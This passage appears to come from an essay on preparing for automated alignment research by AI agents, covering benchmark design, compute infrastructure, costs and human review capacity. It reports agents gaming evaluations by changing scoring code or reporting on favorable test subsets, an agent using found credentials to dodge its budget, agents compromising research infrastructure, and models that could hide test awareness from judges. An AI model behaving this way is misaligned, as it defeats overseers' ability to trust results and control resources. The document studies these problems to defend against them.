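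A method that closes 30% of the gap on nine failures and leaves the tenth unchanged now scores 27%, while one that closes 80% of the gap on a single failure and leaves the rest unchanged scores 8%. The formula counts a failure that gets worse the same as one that doesn't change, so a separate rule rejected any method that made a failure significantly worse.

### Checking what the training damaged

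A model can look safer on nearly any benchmark by refusing more requests. In the run on the 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring submission scored 48 points but refused too many harmless requests. The best submission that passed every check scored 22. Of the 73 submissions that failed a check, 69 refused harmless requests measurably more often than the untrained model. Without the check for these refusals, agents would have spent much of the week building an unhelpful model.

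Other checks rejected models that produced nonsense, which a judge might rate as harmless, and models that showed more signs of knowing they were being tested. The second check is weak because the judge looks for these signs in the model's text, so a model that recognizes a test and doesn't mention it would pass.

A check also needs enough data to detect the damage it is meant to prevent. The instruction-following check that missed large drops in the ten main runs used 200 prompts and rejected a method only if the method's confidence interval lay entirely below the untrained model's. For a model that follows instructions correctly on about 60% of prompts, detecting a drop of 5 percentage points under the same rule would take roughly 1,500 prompts.

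### Keeping the test out of reach

In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents the original code and data behind published scientific benchmarks and asked them to improve the results. On 5 of 12 tasks, the agents gamed the evaluation severely, for instance by reporting results on only a favorable part of the test set or changing the scoring program. The team then moved the test data out of the agents' reach, had a separate agent do the scoring and had another audit the runs for misconduct. Across 20 benchmarks, the auditing agents flagged no runs. Other models audited half of the runs again and also flagged none.

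This is good evidence for the protections as a whole. It doesn't show which one mattered most, because the team made several changes at once, including fixes to unclear metrics and data splits.

Chen and colleagues kept their hidden data under a separate user account that the agents' programs could not read. Their agents submitted a trained model and never saw a test question. In the weak-to-strong experiment, agents had submitted answers to individual questions, which let them learn from small changes in the score.

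Evaluators can also reveal less about each result. Bertran and colleagues repeated their experiment with a single bit of feedback, which told the agent only whether a model had beaten the best so far. The agents did as well as those that saw full scores. One-bit feedback also makes it possible to calculate how far the measured accuracy can be from the true one:

margin = √(ln(2*N*/δ) / (2*n*)).

Here *n* is the number of test questions, *N* is the number of possible feedback histories and δ is the accepted chance of error. With 5,000 questions, at most 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, the largest margin is 4.7 points at 95% confidence. With 200 questions it would be about 24 points, which is too wide to be useful. A tighter version of the formula can roughly halve these margins when accuracy is high, but the guarantee would still be of little use for small benchmarks.

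Writing down a method before scoring it prevents a different kind of error, which is inventing a new explanation after seeing what worked. In the August study, the system locked each agent's short paper before the agent saw a result, and a model checked that the code matched the paper. Agents could still run the same method again. Nobody has tested how much locking the paper first contributes alone. It would probably help more if the system also published the number of attempts behind each winning score, so readers could allow for luck.

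### Failures that nobody can score yet

All of these protections assume that a benchmark exists. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures are new, and that others were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure but could become dangerous in stronger ones. frmsaul adds that some questions are hard to score, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

Agents could not hill-climb on the rate of a rare failure, because the measured rate would nearly always be zero. The week-long runs tested each model in 548 conversations. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would appear in such a test only about 5% of the time, and evaluators would need about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

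Chen and colleagues suggest three ways to fill these gaps. Researchers could train a model to predict the failures of the next generation from the training setup and failures of earlier ones, and check its predictions against past releases. They could develop statistical methods to estimate the rate of a failure too rare to observe directly. And they could build a tool that quickly turns a few transcripts of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test. The third seems the most practical to prepare before a surge, because researchers can try it on old failures and compare its tests with the good benchmarks that already exist for them.

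Existing benchmarks will not fill the gaps quickly. When Zhong and colleagues screened 497 papers from one conference's benchmark track, they could use only ten. Many of the others covered different subjects, but some lacked what an agent needs, such as a reproducible baseline.

### What to check before agents start

Chen and colleagues admitted a benchmark only if its labels were correct, it really differed from the other benchmarks for the same failure, and there was evidence that the model was misbehaving rather than misunderstanding the task. The table combines their requirements with checks that would have caught problems in the other studies.

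| Requirement | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The score measures the intended behavior | Read at least 25 questions and 25 responses. Confirm the labels, and confirm that low scores come from misbehavior. |
| There is room to improve | The untrained model scores between 5% and 90%. A score near zero may mean that it lacks the ability to do the task. |
| The starting point is correct | Two people independently reproduce the baseline. |
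| Noise is small | Train and score the same method with ten random seeds. The spread should be well below the gain that people hope to see. |
| Bad models fail | Score a model that refuses everything, one that writes nonsense, and one trained to behave well only when it recognizes a test. |
| Agents cannot cheat easily | Pay for a 48-hour run in which agents try to raise the score by any means, then fix what they find and repeat the run. |
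| A hidden test exists | It covers the same cause of the failure in different material, and its authors did not build the visible benchmarks. |

Chen and colleagues accepted benchmarks with as few as 25 usable test cases, although most had far more. With 25 cases, the sampling error can be 10 points, which is too much for a score that agents will try to raise 150 times.

The cause of the deception matters in the hidden test because a fix for one cause may not affect another. Lying under pressure and lying on instruction are both deceptive, but training a model against the first may not change the second. If the benchmark measured the first and the hidden test measured the second, a low score on the hidden test would not show that the agents had gamed the benchmark.

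### Signs that a gain is real

Wen and colleagues recommend testing discovered methods on entirely new datasets, because their agents' shortcuts had passed ordinary out-of-distribution tests. The safest test would use a dataset that other people write after the search ends.

A check that takes fewer resources is to have a fresh agent try to reproduce the gain. Bertran and colleagues gave a new agent the training data and a description of the winning method of at most 128 tokens (roughly 100 words), but no access to the test. The agent should be able to reproduce a gain from a good method, but not one that depends on details of the test. When the researchers deliberately pushed agents to overfit, this check caught all 38 overfitted models and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64. It would miss a simple shortcut, such as choosing the most common answer, because that fits easily into a short description.

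Researchers should also check whether higher scores continue to mean safer behavior. Chen and colleagues did this for two failures by running Petri audits on methods from different parts of the leaderboard, and found almost no improvement between the middle and the top. On prompt injection, a mid-ranked method lowered the harm score from 8.7 to 2.5, almost as far as the winner's 2.1. On deception, a mid-ranked method scored 5.4, slightly better than the winner's 5.7.

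With only four methods per failure, this could mean that the agents had nothing more to learn from the benchmarks, that such small models could not get much safer, or that progress had become too slow to measure. In any of these cases, people could audit a few methods during a run to learn when to stop it and give the agents a new benchmark.

For a failure that does limited harm, such as sycophancy, a company could train two versions of a model, one with the winning method and one with a method from the middle of the leaderboard, and have reviewers count sycophantic answers in samples of real conversations. Repeating the count after months of further training on both versions would show whether any improvement lasts.

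## What computing infrastructure and model access agents need

To make use of a reliable score, an agent needs a model to train and a computer to train it on. Before a surge, a company can set up the machines and software and decide which models its agents may work on. These choices partly determine which alignment questions the agents can study.

### One experiment from proposal to score

In the August study of ten alignment failures by Chen and colleagues, one attempt to reduce deception in Gemma-2-2B goes roughly like this:

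1. The agent starts a fresh session in an isolated workspace. It reads a description of the failure, the literature survey, the leaderboard, and a memory file with its own earlier attempts and scores.
2. It searches the web, chooses a method, and writes a short paper and a training program. A monitoring model approves that exact code, so any later edit needs a new approval.
3. The program asks Gemma several hundred questions and turns the answers into training examples. This requires the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) and inference code to run it.
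4. The program trains Gemma for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor (GPU).
5. A separate scoring service tests the trained model and returns only overall scores.
6. The system posts the result and a copy of the code to the shared forum. The agent updates its memory file and starts again.

The weak-to-strong experiment used a similar setup. Wen and colleagues also gave their agents ready-made code for training and running models, and working versions of earlier methods to build on. They kept the forum, the shared code and the important logs outside the workspaces so no agent could delete them by accident. The logs record every failed attempt, and Wen and colleagues suggest using them to train later agents.

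### What happens when agents build the rest themselves

A study of capabilities research shows how much time good infrastructure could save. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten agents turn a 30-billion-parameter model into a useful assistant. Each agent had up to six days and 1,000 GPU-hours on a shared cluster of 64 GPUs, but had to find or write its own training code.

The agents spent much of their time just getting training to run. One agent spent seven hours and 39 test jobs on memory errors, then wrote its own training program, which ran about seven times faster than the standard one. Another agent's job waited almost 31 hours in the queue. A third found that two of its models had not changed because their training runs had crashed, though the cluster listed them as finished. Four agents ran out of storage. A full copy of one of their models takes about 60 gigabytes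 at two bytes per parameter, so about seven copies fill each agent's space.

Agents also blocked one another's jobs. They could reserve ordinary memory for free, so they reserved far more than they needed, and GPUs sat idle because other jobs had no memory left. Huang and colleagues had to set a limit. The rules also prohibited agents from using one another's code, so each had to solve the same problems alone. In a surge, one team could solve these problems once for everybody.

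*RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) moves most of this work from the agents to separate services. Agents send training data and settings to a training service, which returns a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model at one stage of its training. Other services run and score models. GPUs are used only when there is a job to run, so they don't sit idle while an agent thinks. A central system checks every request against the agent's permissions and remaining budget. The services also keep their own records, so people can compare what an agent did with what it reported.

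Services for alignment research would have to offer more than these do. The inference service returns text and tool calls, but 74% of the methods in Chen and colleagues' main sycophancy run changed the model's internal activity, which agents limited to text could not have done. A company that builds services for alignment research in advance should include access to internal activity and allow unusual training methods.

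Budgets also need protection. In one of Meng and colleagues' runs, Claude Opus 5 found the access credentials for its own model in its workspace. It checked whether requests made with them counted against its budget, found that they didn't, and made 15 before the team stopped the run. Those requests cost only $0.06, but thousands of agents with the same access could use a lot of computing power they hadn't been assigned.

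A security failure can make the infrastructure unavailable. In July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. Reinforcement learning on its newest models intended for deployment stopped for two weeks. In August, OpenAI moved its Astra model to higher-security environments, and within a week Astra's share of the GPUs had fallen by a further 59%. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. If a company wants such capacity to go to alignment, it needs alignment projects ready to start that week.

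### Which shared tools improve results

Chen and colleagues removed parts of their system one at a time and had agents work on sycophancy again. The table gives the best result among the first 150 scored methods.

| What the agents could use | Safety gap closed |
|---|---|
| Forum, literature survey and internet | 23.3% |
| Literature survey and internet, but no forum | 17.1% |
| Forum and a stored literature survey, but no internet | 29.4% |
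| Forum only | 20.7% |

Removing the forum lowered performance by about six points, and removing the survey lowered it by nearly nine, but each result comes from a single run, and repeated runs varied by more than that. Agents with a stored survey and no internet did six points better than agents with every resource. Losing web access probably doesn't help that much, so the equally large drop from losing the forum could also be chance.

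Settling this would cost little compared with the value of knowing which tools to build for thousands of agents. If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of six points, 16 runs with the forum and 16 without would have about an 80% chance of detecting a six-point effect. At $3 per GPU-hour, the 32 runs would cost about $54,000, including model use.

How agents read the forum may also matter. During development, Wen and colleagues tried giving agents a keyword-searchable database, a search service they could question in ordinary language, and a copy of every finding in each agent's workspace. The copies worked best. Agents sent the search service little more than keywords, but they could browse local files and come across results they would not have thought to look for. The team did not test this at full scale, and thousands of agents might produce too many findings to browse.

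A shared record can also spread one agent's bias to the others. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) describes a smaller version of the weak-to-strong environment, built to study this, in which two agents cannot talk to each other directly. One can still steer the other by choosing which results to post or by describing its own research direction as more promising. A forum that posts every score automatically, as in the August study, leaves less room for selective reporting, but agents could still influence one another by how they describe their methods.

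### Safety software that agents can use

Agents have seen far more code for general machine learning than for safety research. In 2025, researchers using coding agents for interpretability work found that the agents made small mistakes with PyTorch, a very popular library, such as using an option that some versions lack. But the agents misunderstood what specialized interpretability packages did. The researchers proposed several projects that might each take between a week and three months.

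The simplest infrastructure agents need is documentation they can read. A program can combine a whole package into one large text file, or generate an index of its functions for a coding tool to search. Large packages produce very long files, so someone has to decide what to omit.

Guides based on agents' own mistakes would be shorter. To write one, an agent lists the tasks people use a package for, attempts them, and writes down what it misunderstood along with code that works. A fresh agent then tries new tasks with only the guide, which needs revision wherever that agent fails.

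Agents could also be given ready-made test environments. An environment for research on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into more interpretable parts, would contain the training and evaluation code, so that trying a new variant takes only a small change. It would also list the files an agent may edit. Agents sometimes changed the evaluation code while fixing an ordinary error, such as two arrays of different sizes, and so altered the scores without intending to cheat. The researchers thought that a day spent building a robust environment could easily be worthwhile.

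They also thought these projects would do little for capabilities research, because agents already know the software that capabilities researchers use. That seems right for documentation and guides. Test environments are useful in any field, but one built for sparse autoencoders would not help much elsewhere.

The agents in 2025 were much weaker than current models, which may be able to learn an unfamiliar package from its source code. The researchers also proposed a benchmark of tasks with safety software, ranging from printing the size of one layer's output to replicating a whole paper. They gave it priority because it is hard to judge the other tools without measuring their effect. Running the benchmark on current models with and without the guides would show whether the guides still help. New tools can avoid part of the problem by copying interfaces that agents already know. Meng and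 colleagues used widely adopted formats wherever they could and wrote a short document for each service.

### Which checkpoints researchers need

Companies usually release a model only after all of its training, but many alignment questions require earlier versions.

Researchers need a base model to test a training method from the start. A base model has been through the initial training on text but not the later training that makes it an assistant. In the weak-to-strong experiment, the student was a base model. A finished assistant has already learned which replies people prefer, so it might have done well whatever the teacher's labels were. But safety scores for base models can be misleading. The base model in *RSI Arena* scored better on an honesty benchmark than the finished assistant only because it seldom answered coherently.

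Checkpoints from the early stages of post-training help researchers find when a failure appears. After three more days of training in *RSI Arena*, one model's score for helping with harmful requests rose from 2.6 to 24.5. The agent running the training had submitted eight checkpoints during that time. If the rise happened in one step, a researcher could locate it with about three tests by starting at the middle checkpoint and repeatedly halving the remaining range. They could then look at what the agent had changed in the training. Huang and colleagues have published the submitted checkpoints, so outsiders can do this.

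Models with planted flaws are useful for testing the tools that search for flaws. If an auditing tool finds nothing wrong with a new model, the model may be fine or the tool may be poor. Researchers can tell the difference by running the tool on models deliberately trained to misbehave and on clean copies. The planted flaws should include both subtle and obvious ones, since a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arises by accident.

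One of Chen and colleagues' proposals is a model that predicts the next generation's failures. It would have to learn from successive generations of a model, which would show how failures change as models improve. The company would need to keep each generation's weights, training setup and test results together. But even ten generations provide only nine transitions to learn from, so forecasting would probably also require the smaller models and intermediate checkpoints that companies produce along the way.

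### Two trials near production scale

Most of the published experiments used small models, but two trials tested whether agents' work is useful for the models companies deploy.

In the first, Wen and colleagues used Anthropic's production training system to test on Claude Sonnet 4 a method that agents had discovered on small models. The method estimates how likely each of the weak teacher's labels is to be correct, partly from the student's own verdicts before training, and then trains the student on the corrected labels. It had recovered 78% of the performance gap in the small student, but on Sonnet 4 it raised the score by 0.5 points, which is within noise.

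Wen and colleagues trace the failure to the student's verdicts, which were too weak to correct the labels. They suspect they elicited the verdicts poorly, since they tried only one-letter answers and never let the model reason first. The method depended on a signal that was present in one model and missing, or at least harder to obtain, in another. Conversely, ideas involving reinforcement learning mostly failed on the small models but might work on more capable ones, so agents that only have small models may discard good methods.

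In the second trial, Chen and colleagues had a Claude Sonnet 5 agent work on an early checkpoint of a production model, Claude Opus 4.8. The checkpoint had received some initial training with alignment data but not most of Anthropic's alignment training. Opus 4.8 is slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 (158 against 156 on an index by Epoch AI), so a current model was helping to align a stronger successor, much as it would in a surge. The agent could create training data but not invent new training methods, and it had to reduce all ten failures together.

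In about 60 hours, the agent tried more than 50 solutions. The best one used about 2,400 examples from simple templates and public datasets and reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Published training pipelines for open models have used hundreds of times as much data, including roughly 300,000 preference pairs for Tülu 3, but they had broader aims than reducing ten failures.

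The seven-point difference probably overstates the agent's performance, because the agent chose its solution by its score on this type of audit, while Anthropic also had to prepare the released model for everything the audit doesn't measure. Still, the result suggests that agents can make quick progress when they work directly on the production model. The two trials differ in too many other ways to show that direct access was the cause. Researchers could test this by developing methods for one failure on both a small model and a production checkpoint, then comparing the methods on the production model.

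### What outside researchers can reach

Researchers outside the companies can do a lot of research with open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. The ten main experiments in the August study used such models. Chen and colleagues have published their code and benchmarks, and both Wen and colleagues and Meng and colleagues have released their environments. Outsiders don't need to own GPUs, because they can train open models through a commercial service, as Meng and colleagues' agents do.

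Outsiders mostly have to use commercial interfaces to access the leading companies' own models. They can use these models as research agents or test how the models behave in conversation. They usually can't see the internal activity or obtain earlier checkpoints, so they could not have run the Opus 4.8 trial. Some gain more access by joining a company temporarily. The August study's first author, Chen Yueh-Han, is affiliated with New York University and took part in Anthropic's fellowship program.

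Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute have tested some companies' models before release. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) is about widening access for such tests. A tester may only need to prompt a model, but someone developing a new training method must be able to change it.

Companies have good security reasons to limit access to model weights and early checkpoints. They cannot take back weights that someone has copied, and further training can remove a model's safeguards, as it had in the altered Gemma model that Skye and Eam repaired. Early checkpoints are especially sensitive because they may have most of the final model's abilities but few of its safeguards, which also makes them useful for alignment research.

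A company could reduce the conflict by offering outsiders services like those in *RSIGym*. A researcher would submit training data and code, and the company would train the checkpoint, run approved measurements and return the results without releasing the weights. It could also limit each project's budget and record every request. A trained checkpoint might still answer harmful questions, and submitted code might copy the weights. Staff would have to check for both, so it would be better to start with a few outside groups before a surge than to design the process during one.

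### How much computing power a surge would need

The reported costs allow a rough estimate. Let *m* be the hourly cost of the model that runs an agent, *g* the number of GPUs the agent uses for experiments, and *p* the price of a GPU-hour. Then

cost per agent-hour = *m* + *g* × *p*.

Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour for the model. Huang and colleagues estimate that their study would have cost $47,000 at rental prices, including about $5,000 for model use and other expenses. The remaining $42,000 or so is for about 13,000 GPU-hours, or about $3.20 per GPU-hour. Their GPUs were of a different type from those in the alignment studies, so the estimate below simply assumes $3 per GPU-hour.

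The number of GPUs each agent needs depends on the size of the model it studies. Agents working on the smallest models needed about one each. In the week-long runs on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, each of the twelve agents had eight. The last row of the table shows what 1,000 agents working around the clock would cost. It assumes 64 GPUs, because nobody has reported how many the Opus 4.8 trial used.

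| Model under study | GPUs per agent | Cost per agent-hour | GPUs for 1,000 agents | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 7 billion parameters | 1 | $7 | 1,000 | $61 million |
| 32 to 72 billion parameters | 8 | $28 | 8,000 | $245 million |
| Production model (assumed) | 64 | $196 | 64,000 | $1.7 billion |

In the second row, GPUs for experiments account for 86% of the cost, so a company that budgeted only for running agents would underestimate the total by a factor of seven. The table also leaves out the cost of scoring, which can be substantial. In the week-long run on the 32-billion-parameter model, scoring took about 186,000 audit conversations.

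A thousand agents is not many by current standards. OpenAI's median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in August, and $2,400 a day according to OpenAI's November report. At $4 an hour per agent, $2,400 would keep 25 agents running day and night, so 40 such researchers would have 1,000. These agents mostly don't run experiments continuously, but if each did, using eight GPUs, every researcher would need 200 GPUs.

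Better planning could reduce these amounts, because extra computing often adds little. In *RSI Arena*, GPU use had almost no correlation with benchmark progress. One agent used 19 GPU-hours to produce a model that people preferred to two others that each took about 1,000. When Meng and colleagues doubled the budget in four cases, two results improved slightly, one improved more and one got worse. In Chen and colleagues' run on the 72-billion-parameter model, the best method appeared 80 hours before the end. Stopping then would have saved about 7,700 GPU-hours, or $23,000.

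Failures that take a long time to appear would raise the cost. If each attempt needed eight GPUs for 48 hours, 150 attempts would cost about $173,000 in GPU time, compared with $720 for a typical August run. Five agents working on one attempt at a time would need 60 days. Finishing all 150 within 48 hours would mean running them simultaneously on 1,200 GPUs, so agents couldn't use the results of one attempt to design another.

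## How much AI-produced research people can review

At the pace of the August study of ten alignment failures, 1,000 agents would finish about 105,000 training methods a week. If reading each one took half an hour, a company would need about 1,300 full-time reviewers to keep up. No company has that many qualified people, so most of the work would go unchecked unless reviewers could check it without reading all of it or machines did part of the checking. Review capacity, the amount of research that qualified people can check properly in a given time, may therefore limit how much of a surge in AI labor is useful.

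### What a reviewer has to check

Suppose an agent reports a training method that closes 60% of the safety gap on deception. The reviewer first has to check whether the code matches the paper. The agent may write that it removed all benchmark questions from the training data when its code removed only exact copies, and the reviewer can discover this only by reading the code.

The reviewer next checks whether the result replicates. If they train the model again with new random seeds, the 60% may drop to 45%. Retraining takes mostly computing power rather than the reviewer's attention, provided the agent kept its data, settings and seeds.

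Even a result that replicates may not support the paper's conclusion. A paper claims too much if its title says a method reduces deception but its tests covered only lying under pressure. The first version of the August study also claimed too much when it said that the agents' methods preserved general capability. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from chemistry, a robotic laboratory called A-Lab that made dozens of inorganic compounds. Later scrutiny showed how much its success depended on how it had identified them.

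Ding and colleagues also rank the ways of verifying a claim. They put formal proof checkers at the top, followed by executable tests and physical experiments, with human judgment and a model's own opinion near the bottom. A program can help a good deal with the first two checks, but the third depends mostly on judgment.

### How much a sample reveals

Chen and colleagues collected 1,601 methods. One person spending half an hour on each would need about 800 hours, or 20 working weeks, to read them all. Half an hour is enough to read a short paper and skim the program, but not to rerun anything.

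A reviewer could read a random sample instead. If a share *p* of the methods is flawed, and the reviewer recognizes a flawed method with probability *r*, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of *n* is

1 − (1 − *p* × *r*)^*n*.

If *p* is 2.4%, the share of cases in which AI monitors confirmed cheating, a sample of 50 has a 70% chance of containing at least one flawed method, which the reviewer would still have to recognize.

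| Methods read | Hours | Reviewer recognizes every flaw | Recognizes half | Recognizes a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 70% | 45% | 21% |
| 125 | 63 | 95% | 78% | 45% |
| 250 | 125 | 99.8% | 95% | 70% |

A reviewer who recognizes a fifth of the flaws has to read five times as much for the same chance of finding one. Finding one flaw doesn't reveal where the others are. Finding no flaws in a sample of 50 methods is weak reassurance, because at the 95% confidence level, up to 5.8% of all the methods, or about 93 of the 1,601, could still be flawed. If the reviewer recognizes only half of the flaws, up to about 190 could be flawed. The true share of flawed methods is probably above 2.4%, since that figure leaves out honest mistakes and any cheating that the monitors missed.

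Reading only what somebody intends to use saves far more time. The August study reported one method for each of its ten failures. At 20 hours each, the allowance in the example queue entry, reviewing those ten would take one person five weeks. But 1,000 agents working in teams of five would finish about 700 such runs a week, and reviewing one method from each would still require 350 full-time reviewers. The winning methods are also the most likely to have scored well partly through luck or a shortcut, so they need closer reading than an average method.

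Later methods may take longer to read as well. Chen and colleagues had a model rate every method's complexity, which rose during the runs for all ten failures. Scores rose too, but among methods from the same stage of a run, the more complex ones scored little better or worse. Reviewers could therefore ask for the simplest method whose score is within noise of the best.

### How well people and AI find errors

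The most uncertain number in this arithmetic is *r*, because nobody can count the flaws that every reviewer missed.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 AI-written manuscripts on 372 open problems in mathematics. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the company withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. The error broke the argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. Those three are 0.4% of the total, but this includes only errors that somebody found within a day. A referee who spent a week on each manuscript would need almost 14 years to review them all.

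Some of these manuscripts come with a formal version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A person then mainly has to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, repeats OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". Alignment researchers have no equivalent of Lean for checking a claim that a model is honest.

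In machine learning, reviewers often lack the material they need. Ding and colleagues examined 24 research systems, most of them built on language models. They found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. They call this the "verification gap". A reviewer who has only the code can rerun it, but can't easily tell whether a different result is due to chance, or how many failed runs the system left out.

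Nine of the systems ran a closed loop, in which the results of one experiment lead to the next without human involvement. Only one of the nine had an external check on its results inside the loop, and that system was built before language models came into use. The sample is small, and Ding and colleagues warn that their two coders agreed less on how autonomous each system was than on what it had released.

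The essay *Preparing for Automated Alignment* proposes measuring *r* directly by secretly giving AI safety researchers faulty outputs, or a faulty model, and seeing whether they catch the flaws. Researchers who miss fairly simple flaws are unlikely to catch more complex ones, even if no model is scheming.

The author now thinks this plan mostly doesn't work as it stands, though a similar one might. The closest attempt the essay mentions is an exercise by Marks and colleagues, in which several interpretability teams examined a model that had been tampered with. Exercises like this probably make ordinary review look more effective than it would be, because the teams have one model to study and good reason to suspect it, while a reviewer in a surge would see hundreds of papers that all look normal.

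The author also suggests skipping the experiment and working on remedies, on the assumption that researchers are quite bad at finding flaws. That assumption is cautious, but a company would still need to know whether reviewers catch 20% of flaws or 60% to decide how many reviewers it needs and which remedy to pay for.

A company could measure what share of flaws its reviewers catch by slipping flawed papers into their normal work, after telling them that it will do this from time to time. With 60 planted flaws, a catch rate of 60% would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Reading the 60 papers would take only 30 hours. Most of the effort would go into making the flaws realistic, and agents could help with that, as in the hidden-error exercise that Bowkis and colleagues proposed.

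### A flood of papers in theoretical computer science

Theoretical computer scientists already have more papers than they can comfortably read. *STOC 2027 Submissions*, the public list for one of the field's leading conferences, listed 1,665 papers in November 2026, compared with about 800 in each of the two previous years. The number may fall because the list predates the deadline for a required video, and the conference treats papers without one as withdrawn.

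Submissions to other conferences have grown too. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* reports increases of 50% at SODA and 66% at ITCS, both theory conferences. At ICLR, a large machine learning conference, submissions rose from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year.

STOC's program committee has 99 members. If they did all the reading, with three members per paper, each would read about 50 papers, or four a week between the submission deadline and the February decisions. With 800 papers, each would read 24. The committee also uses outside reviewers, but they come from the same community, which did not double in a year.

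The committee's explanation is that AI tools let people make progress on important problems without understanding the problem or the area. It wants to remain able to discuss each paper, maintain the standard of the papers, and keep the conference a place where speakers can answer questions about their work. The table lists the committee's main rules, which the committee calls experiments. Most of the possible drawbacks come from the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's discussion of the rules in Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026).

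| Rule | Purpose | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|
| At most five papers per author | Leaves time to discuss each paper | Students with a very active advisor may lose out |
| Authors are named and human | Somebody stands behind the work | Reviewers may favor well-known names |
| Submissions are public | Discourages unfinished drafts and lets reviewers use AI without breaching confidentiality | Authors may hold work back |
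| An author explains the paper in a 20-to-30-minute video | Shows that an author understands it | Reviewers may mark down people who aren't native speakers of English |
| Authors and reviewers may use AI but must disclose it | Helps reviewers check proofs and earlier work | Reviewers may rely on it too much |

Some rules limit how much reviewers have to read. Under STOC's call for papers, the committee has to read only the abstract, the table of contents and the first twelve pages, and can choose whether to read the rest. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers don't have to watch an author's video talk, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

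It is too early to know how well the cap works. Even with it in place, submissions exceeded the 1,200 to 1,600 that the committee had thought reasonable to expect. A cap per author does little if the growth comes from new authors. That may be why ICLR limits people who have never published at a major conference in its field to one paper each, and everyone else to 20. *How can research platforms deal with the 'slop' deluge?* (Jones, 2026) reports that arXiv, the largest preprint server, now caps individual submissions as well.

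Researchers disagree about how much AI can reduce reviewers' work. Fortnow thinks that recent models have become much better at checking proofs, which would free committee members to judge a paper's quality. Feige also expects AI to make reviewing faster and better (*A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, 2026). DeMillo and Lipton object that a proof becomes shared knowledge only once people have read, criticized and absorbed it (*The Industrialization of Noise*, 2026). Human attention is finite, so they expect a flood of manuscripts to overwhelm it, whether or not a machine has checked them.

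A company may not need the kind of understanding DeMillo and Lipton have in mind for a training method that passes good tests. Their objection is stronger for a safety assessment, where somebody has to explain why the tests are good enough.

A company could easily copy the cap, since it controls its agents and can limit each team to one result per run. The video would be less useful, because an agent can fluently explain a mistaken result, while a person who doesn't understand a proof will probably explain it badly. The company would learn more by having the person who plans to use the result explain it without the agent's help.

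### Ways to stretch review capacity

Agents can make their work easier to read. Before seeing a score, the August agents had to write a short paper on each method, which gave its motivation, at least five references, the training objective, the data and the settings. One monitor checked the code for forbidden data and help from stronger models. Another rejected a method if its code differed materially from the paper, or if the paper left out anything needed to reproduce the run.

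This automates much of the reviewer's first check. But the monitor that looked for forbidden data ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, so it may miss the same mistakes they do. Papers written before the results also can't help a reviewer judge the conclusion.

AI reviewers can also sort papers before a person sees them. STOC 2026 offered authors optional AI feedback meant to find technical mistakes before submission. If a similar screen caught 90% of the 39 methods with confirmed cheating and wrongly flagged 10% of the rest, people could read only the flagged papers, about 190 instead of 1,601. That would take 96 hours instead of 800.

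Four flawed methods would still get through, and someone who read 50 of the papers that passed would have only a 13% chance of seeing any of them. Planting flaws would test the screen much better than reading a sample. Chen and colleagues point to an existing benchmark of sabotaged machine learning code, which could be used to compare AI reviewers. AI reviewers are also weak at judging severity. In the Kirgis study, their reviews listed fatal flaws among many minor ones.

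Separate agents can take over most of the replication. In the August study, one attempt cost about $11, including the graphics processor. Repeating all 1,601 would therefore cost about $18,000, compared with $120,000 for researchers to read them at $150 an hour. Having a fresh agent work only from the written description is a stricter test than rerunning the original code, because the agent won't inherit the code's bugs. This kind of check caught every overfitted model in the experiment by Bertran and colleagues, with few false alarms.

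However, if an agent raised its score by exploiting a flaw in the benchmark, a second agent can reproduce the gain perfectly. Agents running on the same model may also misread a description in the same way, so using a model from another developer would help. Replication is cheap only when experiments are short. Repeating a run that used eight graphics processors for 48 hours would cost more than $1,100.

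Bowkis and colleagues propose condensing the research into a few new studies, which would leave people with less to read. This could work well when most papers are variations on one idea. For example, nearly all the August methods on sycophancy trained the model on its own answers, so a few careful experiments might represent more than 200 methods.

The new studies would be scored by how well they predict the original conclusions, so they could score well while leaving out the exceptions. If 39 of 1,601 papers reach a different conclusion from the rest, a summary that leaves them out can still predict 97.6% of the conclusions correctly. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest training agents to raise this score, which would give the agents little reason to keep the exceptions. A separate score for surprising results might help, though somebody would have to decide what counts as surprising.

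Companies can also train reviewers before the surge. Bowkis and colleagues mention selecting and training judges carefully, and designing interfaces that require agents to point out the important decisions in their work. They expect that these measures won't be enough on their own, because human judgment is limited. The gains could still be large. If a week of practice on papers with planted flaws raised the share that 30 reviewers catch from 40% to 60%, they would find as many flaws as 45 untrained people. The week would cost $180,000 at $150 an hour. The main risk is that reviewers learn to recognize only the mistakes older agents made, so the practice papers should come from the newest agents available.

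### Signs that review is keeping pace

A company can easily measure its backlog. If 30 full-time reviewers each spend 20 hours on a project, they can review 60 projects a week. Agents that deliver 70 a week would create a backlog of 260 projects in half a year, and a new result would then wait more than four weeks for a reviewer. During a surge that lasts only a year, agents would base a lot of further work on results nobody had checked.

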